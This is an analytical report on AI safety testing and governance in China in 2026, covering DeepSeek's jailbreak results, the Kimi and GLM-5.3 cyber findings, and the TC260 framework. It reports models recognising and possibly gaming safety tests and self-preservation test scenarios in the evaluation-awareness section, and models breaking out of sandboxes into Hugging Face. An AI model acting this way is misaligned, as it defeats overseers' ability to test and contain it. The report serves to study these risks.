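Testing every model by the same rules avoids punishing Chinese developers for dangers that American models share. It also gives Moonshot a commercial reason to look for those dangers before publishing, since it would lose American customers if a model failed. But Moonshot could skip the test, give up its American sales and post the weights anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could keep powerful AI from spreading, because malicious users could get similar models elsewhere.

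Another weakness of the Just Security proposal is that taking a model off the market would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Regulators could do this if later tests revealed a flaw, and American companies would then have to stop selling services built on the model.

Even a test before release may come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still evaluating them internally, before any official pre-release review would have begun. A rule meant to prevent such incidents would also have to cover how developers contain models during testing.

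## Safety checks at DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, and the warnings of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 China still had no rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, as the Russian security news site SecurityLab pointed out. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies choose to publish, and a published "safety test" can measure different things. Some tests measure how well a filter around the model blocks harmful content, and others measure how often a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals. A capability test measures whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, which can't be inferred from good results on filtering and refusals.

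### DeepSeek's published results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports detailed safety results for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. It scores DeepSeek's models both with and without the company's external filter, which makes it useful for assessing the safety of open-weight models.

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They grouped the subjects under discrimination, crime (including terrorism, drug-making and cyberattacks), harm to people, and ethics. The paper's description of the categories does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, nor political offences such as subversion, which come first in China's national test standard. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample that people also judged, its verdicts matched theirs more than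 95% of the time.

R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without the filter and 8.5% with it, slightly better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10.7%. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about crime, but this holds only for the filtered service, where 6.6% of the answers were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, worse than R1's unfiltered average across all questions.

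R1's safety score also fell without its filter on another test, from 89.3% to 35% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. DeepSeek says R1 did poorly on this test because it supplied copyrighted song lyrics that it should have refused to write out. The 35% therefore probably overstates the danger.

Copyright does not explain the jailbreak results. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak instructions and attached them at random to questions from its own set. The table gives the share of unsafe answers without and with these instructions.

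| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter on, R1 responded more safely to jailbroken requests than to plain questions, but only because the system refused 87.3% of the jailbroken ones. A filter can probably recognise a stock jailbreak easily, but it may do much worse against a new one.

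R1's unfiltered result is the one that matters for anyone who downloads the weights. DeepSeek concludes that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because people who run them locally lack the company's filter, and it advises developers to add something comparable. This is sensible advice for a company building a customer service bot, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to follow it.

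The results also came late for anyone deciding whether the weights should be public. R1 was available from January 2025, and the paper uses comparison scores that DeepSeek took from a public leaderboard that April.

Nature later published DeepSeek's work on R1. Fang Liang, quoted by tech360.tv, thought this might encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety, provided they want to publish in leading journals. It does not seem to have made such openness a habit at DeepSeek itself. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's next major model, lists sections on architecture, training, benchmark scores, Chinese writing, search and office work, but no heading mentions safety.

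### What DeepSeek reportedly tested in private

DeepSeek has also evaluated its models for frontier risk, according to a South China Morning Post report that other outlets repeated. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the company has not published the results, and that the timing and scope are unknown. But according to a version of the story on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the tests focused on self-replication (whether a model can copy itself to other machines) and cyberattacks.

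These reports all seem to rely on one anonymous account, so the number of outlets that carried it adds little to its credibility. If the account is accurate, DeepSeek was testing for some of the dangers that TC260 describes in its frameworks, though no rule required it to. The reports do not mention biological weapons.

Chang and Hsiao suggest that companies keep information about risk confidential because Beijing itself is cautious. SCSP, an American think tank that studies technology and national security, adds a commercial reason in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). It argues that a Chinese developer usually worries less about a future dangerous capability than about breaking today's rules, especially on political content, because a violation can threaten its business. Publishing evidence that a model is good at attacking networks would draw officials' attention to a company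 and bring it little obvious reward.

In 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It warned that the DeepSeek models' security shortcomings could put developers and consumers at risk.

### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, which does security research, joined researchers from two universities and several Chinese security firms in trials of GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) launched in August 2026. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the trials turned up 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high risk. Some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS.

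The article calls this red-teaming, which usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but the testers mostly tested the model's skill on other people's software. The results are strong evidence of cyber capability, but they don't show whether GLM-5.3 refuses an attacker's request. Tencent evidently has staff who can measure this kind of skill, though their work on GLM-5.3 doesn't establish that they have measured it in Tencent's own models.

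Other organisations have tested Alibaba's Qwen models. In DeepSeek's tests, Qwen2.5 72B was safer than either unfiltered DeepSeek model, both on plain questions and under jailbreaks. It averaged 95.3% on six public safety benchmarks, just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores for newer Qwen models vary widely. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, gave one of them 84% for resisting jailbreaks and another only 32%, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. Claude scored 100%, a DeepSeek model 87% and the older Kimi K2 42%.

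A more recent Alibaba model did better. In June 2026, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research tried an old jailbreak on several Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The following month, Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 by another method. Alibaba's result shows only that its model met a minimum requirement, resistance to a known jailbreak.

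The best public evidence on the dangerous capabilities of Alibaba's models is still CAICT's 2025 study of coding models, which included some of Alibaba's. CAICT has since begun a new round of tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights tests of coding models, smartphones and agents, but none on biology.

Chinese researchers can test AI models for biological risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, assessed models for seven kinds of frontier risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and strategic deception. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent could draw on these methods.

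### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, tried to measure how often Chinese developers publish safety results. Reuters reported its findings on 9 October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them. The firm reviewed 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun:

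- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model;
- nine of those, or 1.1% of all releases, had the result at or before launch;
- for 813 releases, or 94.9%, the researchers found no safety disclosure.

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety information but no result for the particular model.

According to SecurityLab, a result counted only if it concerned a specific version and covered a subject such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general promise to build safe AI would not count. SecurityLab reports that results for 16 models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so results with a typical delay would have come too late to inform that decision.

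Not all nine results available at launch concerned the dangers that Mindgard raised, and only four described how the model behaved. Only three documents included tests of cyber or biological capability, and GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of these capabilities. Reasoning models did little better than the rest, with no published result for 93% of their releases.

The count is an imperfect measure of how careful a company is. If it treats each minor variant as a separate release, a company that tested its main model thoroughly and then posted ten smaller versions would score one out of 11. The period also starts in 2021, well before most developers anywhere published such tests. But these weaknesses can hardly explain the figure for reasoning models, which are recent and often among a company's most capable.

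SemiAnalysis counted publications rather than tests, and China Economic Review notes that companies could have tested in private. Many of the 813 models probably went through some testing, because any chatbot that a company files with the CAC needs a security assessment, which the company keeps private. DeepSeek's reported work on self-replication would not show up in the count either.

Private testing may be enough for a regulator who can ask to see the results, but it is little help to a hospital abroad deciding whether to trust a downloaded Qwen model. Because the official tests do not require questions about weapons, an unpublished assessment may not have covered them.

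SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so the 3.6% figure alone does not show that they publish less than American ones. A comparison would require applying the same definitions of a release and a result to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) grades companies on their overall safety practices. It found that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk, and that the rest of the industry was "far behind" on basic transparency.

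The institute's companion table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists which capability tests each company has published. It includes details such as whether a company ran its final tests on the version it released. The table also notes that Anthropic published cyber results but that its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber risk at any level. Publishing the results therefore did not commit the company to holding back a model that failed the tests.

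### Models that notice they are being tested

Neo Research also found in June 2026 that Chinese models had become much better at recognising when they were being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The laboratory's founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu fictional scenarios that Anthropic had developed. In each scenario, something threatens the model's goals or continued operation, and the testers watch whether it misbehaves to protect itself.

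Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that in a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. Neo Research attributes the rise to the models' greater overall ability.

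Neo told Chow that a developer's tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed". Constantin makes the stronger claim that the models adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. The percentages do not establish this, because they measure how often a model recognises a test. A model can remark that a scenario looks invented and still act as it otherwise would have, and some experiments have found only small changes in behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, which would make the score too low.

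Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model has recognised the test, but bad behaviour still counts against it. Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi therefore remains good evidence of a weakness even though K2.6 often notices tests, while Moonshot's "high refusal rate" in its own testing is a little less reassuring. Good results under the national standard are also less reassuring, because its plain questions, drawn in bulk from a question bank, look very much like a test.

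### What OpenAI and Anthropic warned of

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. SCSP describes his proposal as one of several renewed calls by American AI leaders that month. The worry was that models were improving faster than people could evaluate and secure them. Beijing dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China.

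The summer's incidents had made loss of control seem less distant. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) dates the renewed debate to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Another worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities with little human help. If that happened quickly, a model could outgrow the tests and safeguards designed for it. An Anthropic researcher resigned over this and warned that people building the technology sincerely believed it could "kill us all" within a decade. Anthropic also mentioned existential dangers in its IPO prospectus.

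According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It later stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

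In September, Anthropic disclosed that people had sought help with biological weapons from one of its own models, a danger much like the one in the Kimi case. On 29 September, the day the BBC reported on Kimi, the company published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a warning about a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the Claude models when their safeguards were on.

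Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3 ended that head start, although they accept that defenders can use the Chinese model too.

Z.ai, by contrast, said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

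Both descriptions could be accurate. Z.ai may have protected its own service reasonably well and still published a model that was easy to misuse, because the screening and monitoring would not come with the weights. The delay would have helped defenders if they had access during it, but it could make the downloaded copy safer only if Z.ai used the time to strengthen the refusals.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

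OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if governments restricted cheaper open models from China, which compete with their own. NIST found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on five of seven benchmarks. The two American companies have reportedly lobbied regulators in the United States about Chinese open models, according to *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026). A coordinated slowdown might also suit them, since it would favour whoever is ahead. Beijing sees the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

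The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check their claims, and others have been able to check a fair number of them. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's, and also found that the model had unusually strong cyber skills for an open-weight system. DeepSeek reported that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks, although it had an interest in saying otherwise. The rates at which attackers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards are less certain because they come from Anthropic, which designed the tests and sells the model that did best in them.

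Much of what the companies disclosed was also bad for their own image. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not embarrass anyone in China, and a company that only wanted to frighten customers away from Kimi would have little reason to halt its own training. Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret. Its passage on existential danger does little to advertise the company, but it is also weak evidence of what the executives believe, because lawyers put remote risks into such documents to protect a company from lawsuits.

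The companies' motive matters more when they propose a remedy than when they describe a danger. Another laboratory can check a published bypass rate by repeating the test. But choosing between a ban on Chinese models, a test for every model and a slowdown by all developers is a political decision, and each option helps some companies more than others.

### Warnings from Chinese executives

Some Chinese executives have acknowledged the risks, though usually less dramatically than Amodei. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes AI chips and models, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", but accepted the need for balance. Thorbecke, who quotes the remark from Reuters, thinks speeding up is the wrong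 answer for both countries.

Xu was right that Chinese models trail the American ones. DeepSeek put V4 about three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning, and NIST estimated a gap of about eight months in overall capability. But by either estimate, Chinese developers would match the American models involved in that summer's incidents in well under a year. Kimi K3 had already left a test sandbox in August. A developer that waits to feel the risks before preparing for them may already have published its model's weights.

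Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, has given a more direct warning. According to Thorbecke, he co-wrote a recent company paper that describes the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy". That is much weaker than a call to slow down, but it shows that concern about agents reaches the top of one of China's best-known developers.

SCSP notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. SemiAnalysis's count suggests that such promises have so far produced few published results.

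Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, Chinese developers may face the risks Xu described sooner than he expected.

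## Beijing's answer in September 2026

In September 2026 Chinese officials dismissed American proposals to slow AI development. That month TC260 warned, in the third version of its safety framework, that AI might advance beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. Beijing seems to have considered these positions compatible. Its leaders want the state to keep AI under control while Chinese companies develop it quickly, and they saw the proposed slowdown as a way to hold China back.

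### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping had set out this approach in July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reported. Intrinsic risks come from faults in the technology, such as a model's tendency to invent facts, and derivative risks come from its effects on society, such as lost jobs.

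In Shanghai, Xi also announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through which China hopes to shape international rules for AI. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), all 29 founding members belong to the Global South, in which the think tank includes Russia. Xi promised to help Global South countries build their own AI skills and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

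That promise made it hard to accept the slowdown Dario Amodei proposed two months later. His proposal covered only the most advanced models, so poorer countries could have kept adopting existing ones. But Xi could hardly offer to help them catch up and then endorse a plan from one of the American companies already ahead.

Open-weight models also help China's diplomacy. Chatham House argues that Chinese models appeal to foreign users because they are cheap to run and anyone can download and adapt them. It says their popularity strengthens China's claim to a leading role in writing the rules. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before the conference opened and showed it on a stand there. Stopping Moonshot from publishing the weights later that month would have weakened the case Beijing had just made.

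Xi called for laws, regulations, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. In September, within two months of his speech, TC260 put almost the same list into its framework, which gives guidance to engineers. The framework added early warning of risks and stated the same aim of keeping AI under human control. Legislation is moving more slowly, and in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting only that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law.

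### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei and other American AI leaders by calling the idea of a slowdown "fearmongering". State media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to SCSP. In this view, the United States is using talk of safety to contain a rival, as it once tried to contain the Soviet Union.

TC260 takes a similar view of American trade policy in its safety framework. Among the risks to AI supply chains, it lists "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. The passage does not name the United States, but most readers in China would have understood the reference. Beijing therefore counts American export controls as an AI safety risk.

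The Cold War argument has some merit, since a freeze would favour whoever was ahead when it began, and American companies were ahead. But it is about the motives of the people giving the warning, not about whether advanced models are becoming harder to control, which TC260's experts thought serious enough to raise in their preface.

On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article about the danger from American models. The Straits Times reported that Chen singled out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible serious threats to Chinese networks that support essential services, such as power and banking. Chen had grounds for concern. Defenders had already used Mythos to find thousands of software flaws, and attackers could use the same skill against Chinese networks.

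Chen's ministry is China's civilian intelligence service, responsible for espionage abroad and political security at home. That month, Chen published an essay on AI risk in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. SCSP calls it an unusually comprehensive public account of the subject from the security apparatus. Chen named six categories of risk, beginning with political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest.

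He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more technology made in China. A slowdown would have worked against his goal of making more technology at home. A minister who believes a rival already has powerful tools for attacking networks will want his own country to develop better defences, and may well see a pause as the more dangerous choice.

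State television presented China's position as moderate. A CCTV News programme discussed the American calls under a heading that said China had always given weight to both safety and development.

### What TC260 put in its third framework

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared. The document is about 130 pages long, with the Chinese text followed by an English version. It is guidance from a standards committee, prepared under the CAC's direction. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) introduced it as something "the Chinese government issued", which could make it sound like a regulation.

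Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who called the framework a yardstick for regulators, also told CCTV News that consumers would have more confidence in companies that followed it. This gives companies a reason to comply only if consumers can tell which ones do, and Chinese developers publish very little about their safety tests.

In the opening principles, TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It also wants prompt action against risks to the public, national security and human survival, and research into common rules for catastrophic risks. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. A company could use one to test a hosted chatbot with a limited group of users. A sandbox would be much less useful for open weights, because supervision would end once the company uploaded the weights.

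TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- inherent risks, which come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing systems;
- application risks, which arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, beginning with agents, robots and cyberattacks;
- derivative risks, which affect society, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

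The English headings call the last class both "secondary" and "derivative".

TC260 also covers loss of control outside the last class, because it lists rule-breaking and deception of testers by models as inherent risks. In 2024 it treated loss of control as an ethical risk. By 2026 it also treated uncontrolled behaviour as a fault engineers can test for and try to correct in existing models.

TC260 makes its strongest statement in the preface, where it writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn and optimise on their own and improve recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

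This is very similar to the American worry about recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI and Anthropic took as a reason to consider slowing down. TC260 concluded that regulators should watch closely and adjust quickly. It calls its method "running alongside" the technology and has issued a new version of the framework every year since 2024. Wen described this pace to CCTV News as taking small, quick steps.

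Annual revision may be too slow for the danger described in the preface. Wen said the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks came at the end of 2025, only a few months after the second framework. TC260 took most of another year to give agents their own category. The CAC and two other bodies had issued guidelines on agents in May, but a self-improving model could change a great deal between revisions.

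### How the framework would grade Kimi

TC260 says the response to a risk should depend on how serious it is. As in 2025, it grades risks by setting, intelligence and scale, and sets out the principles in Appendix 1. CCTV News quoted Wen as saying that developers should take stricter precautions when the risk is higher and may relax them when it is lower.

A grader could judge all three for Moonshot's own chat site, because the company knows what the site offers, can test the model behind it and can count its users. The published weights are harder to grade because nobody knows on the day of the upload whether the model will end up in a homework app, in a hospital or on a criminal's server, or how many copies will be running a year later.

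That leaves the model's intelligence as the only factor a grader could measure before release. Assuming the worst about the other two would put almost every capable open model in a high grade and annoy developers. If the grader instead assumed ordinary use, the grade would not reflect the misuse that Mindgard demonstrated. A sensible compromise would be to grade open weights mainly on what the model can do without its refusals, since people who download it can remove them.

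The framework assigns responsibilities more broadly than the 2023 measures on generative AI do. Those measures bind providers, and it is unclear whether a company becomes one by posting weights for download. TC260 distinguishes model developers, service providers and users, and it gives separate safety guidance for developing models and for running applications. The developer guidance is therefore meant for companies like Moonshot, which developed Kimi, even when someone else runs the model. On paper, this fills a gap in the 2023 measures, but unlike those measures, the framework is only advice and not law.

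According to CCTV News, companies should also have internal rules and an emergency procedure that let them detect, locate and deal with problems. Government departments are to focus on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment.

### Weapons, jailbreaks and open models

Earlier versions of the framework had already covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version, which China Daily quoted, TC260 also warned that misuse of AI for such weapons could undermine existing systems of control and threaten peace and security in every region.

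SCSP writes that the CAC's latest framework recognises biological risks from AI. But the Chinese news report it links to is dated 1 September, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, so SCSP may have meant the 2025 text. In either version, a warning about weapons would have been guidance and could not have made Moonshot test Kimi's answers about pathogens.

TC260 is specific about cyberattacks. It writes that attackers can now use everyday language to make AI carry out complex operations, and that AI could be used to build and spread self-directed cyberweapons. As a result, defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system, which in a severe case could cause a widespread incident without warning.

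TC260 supports the point with research in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks and broke out of test environments. It names no models there, but Kimi K3 had done both that summer.

Jailbreaks fall under what TC260 calls injection attacks, in which an attacker adds malicious instructions to the input, or designs the input to exploit a weakness, so that the model bypasses its guardrails and produces "illegal information". That describes what Mindgard did to Kimi fairly well. Defining the harm as illegal information also reflects the CAC's long experience with prohibited content. But a tester who checks only whether a weapons recipe is illegal would not learn whether it works, which is more important.

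TC260 gives insufficient safety training as one reason a model's protections are unreliable. A model that has not properly learned its rules may refuse one version of a request and answer another.

The passage most relevant to Kimi compares closed and open models. TC260 writes that in closed models, the company alone designs the protections, outsiders struggle to audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the model may be poor at telling situations apart. In open models, people may remove, weaken or get around the protections, and no one can update or repair every copy.

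TC260 accurately describes the weaknesses of both closed and open models. Hugging Face ran into the weakness of closed models in July, when an American model wrongly treated its questions about a break-in as a hacking attempt. Mindgard's findings about Kimi K2.6 illustrate the weakness of open ones. The Chinese state promotes open models abroad, so TC260 deserves credit for stating their central problem so plainly.

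Version 3.0 also covers how people download and use open-source models. CCTV News said it specified prohibited conduct and drew "red lines", but did not report which acts were prohibited. Wen's reply was about balancing safety with innovation. The prohibitions could influence a Chinese company that wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, but someone who downloads Kimi in another country to misuse it would have no reason to follow them.

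### Outside testers and unanswered warnings

Chinese officials have accepted some role for outsiders in checking AI. The Straits Times reported that China's standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments and include a role for outside evaluators and security researchers in testing and auditing open models. But China had not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocated.

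Mindgard's work on Kimi was a test of this kind. The firm was independent, examined open models, and took its results to the developer first. If Moonshot had followed the spirit of the standards, it would have read the email of 27 July and replied. But letting researchers test a model does not oblige a company to listen to them, and a foreign firm has less influence over a Chinese developer than an evaluator the developer has hired.

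Li Yangchun, whose institute helped prepare the framework, told CCTV News that tests should change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies share incident reports, warnings and knowledge with organisations that use AI and with security companies. Industry bodies could then have warned Chinese companies running Kimi about the jailbreak, if Moonshot or Mindgard had reported it to them.

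Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that the gaps in testing went beyond guardrails to include a lack of regular professional tests for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components, which give attackers a hidden way in. His remarks suggest that the CAC's own specialists considered the testing system unfinished in mid-September.

### Whether anyone could have enforced it against Moonshot

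The framework came out too late to affect how Moonshot handled Kimi. Moonshot had published K3's weights seven weeks earlier, and Mindgard had made its findings public two days before. The 2025 version, which warned about weapons and malicious open models, was in place throughout, but it was no more binding than the new one.

If TC260 had published version 3.0 in June, Moonshot would have had a clear description of the jailbreak problem, advice for model developers and a warning that nobody can repair every copy of an open model. A careful company could have responded by letting outsiders attack K3 before uploading the weights, but the framework would not have penalized a company that skipped this testing to stay on schedule.

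The possible route to Moonshot's computers that Mindgard described would have fallen under a different heading in TC260's framework, which covers flaws, backdoors and faulty settings in the platforms that run AI and in the plug-ins and interfaces that agents use. Moonshot controls those computers and could repair them at once. If it had refused, the authorities could have used the Cybersecurity Law and other binding rules that predate the framework.

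The CAC could also have used the 2023 measures to act on the jailbreak where it affected the Kimi chat site. Officials could have used the framework to help explain what Moonshot had failed to do, but their power to punish the company would have come from the measures.

Before 27 July, a CAC official could have telephoned Moonshot and asked it to delay releasing the weights. Chinese AI companies are in regular contact with the regulator and have good reasons to keep it happy, so a request based on a non-binding document might have been enough. After 27 July, the CAC could at most have asked Moonshot to replace the files on its download page.

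No Chinese authority could have forced an American or British company running its own copy of Kimi to follow the framework. Enforcement would have been up to the American or British government.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington in late September, shortly before the BBC published its report on Kimi. The White House announced two agreements on AI, which SCSP summarises. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the dangers and advantages of the technology, and officials were to meet by November. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The governments would also open a direct channel for contacting each other about incidents.

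Neither government promised a slowdown. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was also China's position. During the visit, Xi called for joint efforts to prevent AI misuse and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump said afterwards that he still intended to beat China in the race to develop advanced AI.

The American president had thus sided with Beijing against American companies that wanted a slowdown, while both governments acknowledged that AI could cause incidents serious enough to need a direct line between them. Such a line makes some sense as a way to manage a race, because rivals who don't trust each other enough to stop can still benefit from a quick explanation when something goes wrong, especially if one might mistake an escaped model for a deliberate attack.

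The July break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, shows what such a channel could be for. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether the American government was behind it. A call could not have proved that the break-in was an accident, but the company's logs might have helped to show it.

The channel fits the Kimi case less well. A jailbreak by a private British firm is not obviously a superintelligence incident, and the model involved was far from superintelligent. A lack of communication was also not the main problem with K3. British and American testers published their assessment of its cyber capabilities four days before Moonshot released the weights, and anyone in Beijing could have read it. A direct line would have helped only if an official at the other end had the authority and the desire to delay the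 release.

Neither the dialogue nor the telephone line commits the two countries to test models for dangerous abilities, share the results or limit the publication of model weights. The governments could still take up any of these subjects in the dialogue.

### Safety, regime security and competition

Analysts disagree about how far Beijing's statements reflect real concern about AI safety. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that China had begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI and the need for international coordination, even as it invested heavily in the technology. China had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association that February. The association describes itself as the Chinese counterpart of the safety institutes in Britain and the United States, but in Chinese it is named a research network. Unlike Britain's institute,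 it has not taken on official testing of new models.

In an October 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan and Singer saw a similar broadening of concern in TC260's second framework, but called the Party's focus on information content "unwavering". On this view, the state is now concerned about frontier risks as well as political content.

Channing Lee argues in an SCSP article that the United States and China are having different debates. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast AI should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure it. In China the main tension is between control and speed. The Party wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly, but fears that AI could weaken its command over information, data and social order.

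Lee finds both sides of this tension in the bureaucracy, with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC leaning towards control, and MIIT and the NDRC towards speed. The national plan targets more than 90% adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres and show results. Lee accepts that the division is imperfect, since MIIT helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework.

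China also has a smaller community that works on frontier risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that AI must not cross. Chinese academics have joined international safety initiatives. Lee thinks this community has far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. The armed forces do not seem to want restraint either, as they made the use of AI and related technologies in warfare a formal objective in 2019.

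Xi's phrase "human control" is central to the dispute. Lee asks whose control Xi means. Chatham House answers that in China the phrase effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. Chatham House also sees the promotion of open models and WAICO as part of a contest with the United States over who sets the rules.

Beijing's concern about loss of control could be sincere even if regime security explains much of it. If no human could control an AI system, the Party could not control it either, and a government that values its authority so highly has good reason to fear such a system. The preface to the framework therefore fits both Lee's account and Carnegie's. The refusal to slow down also fits both, if officials think that falling behind the United States would put the Party at risk too.

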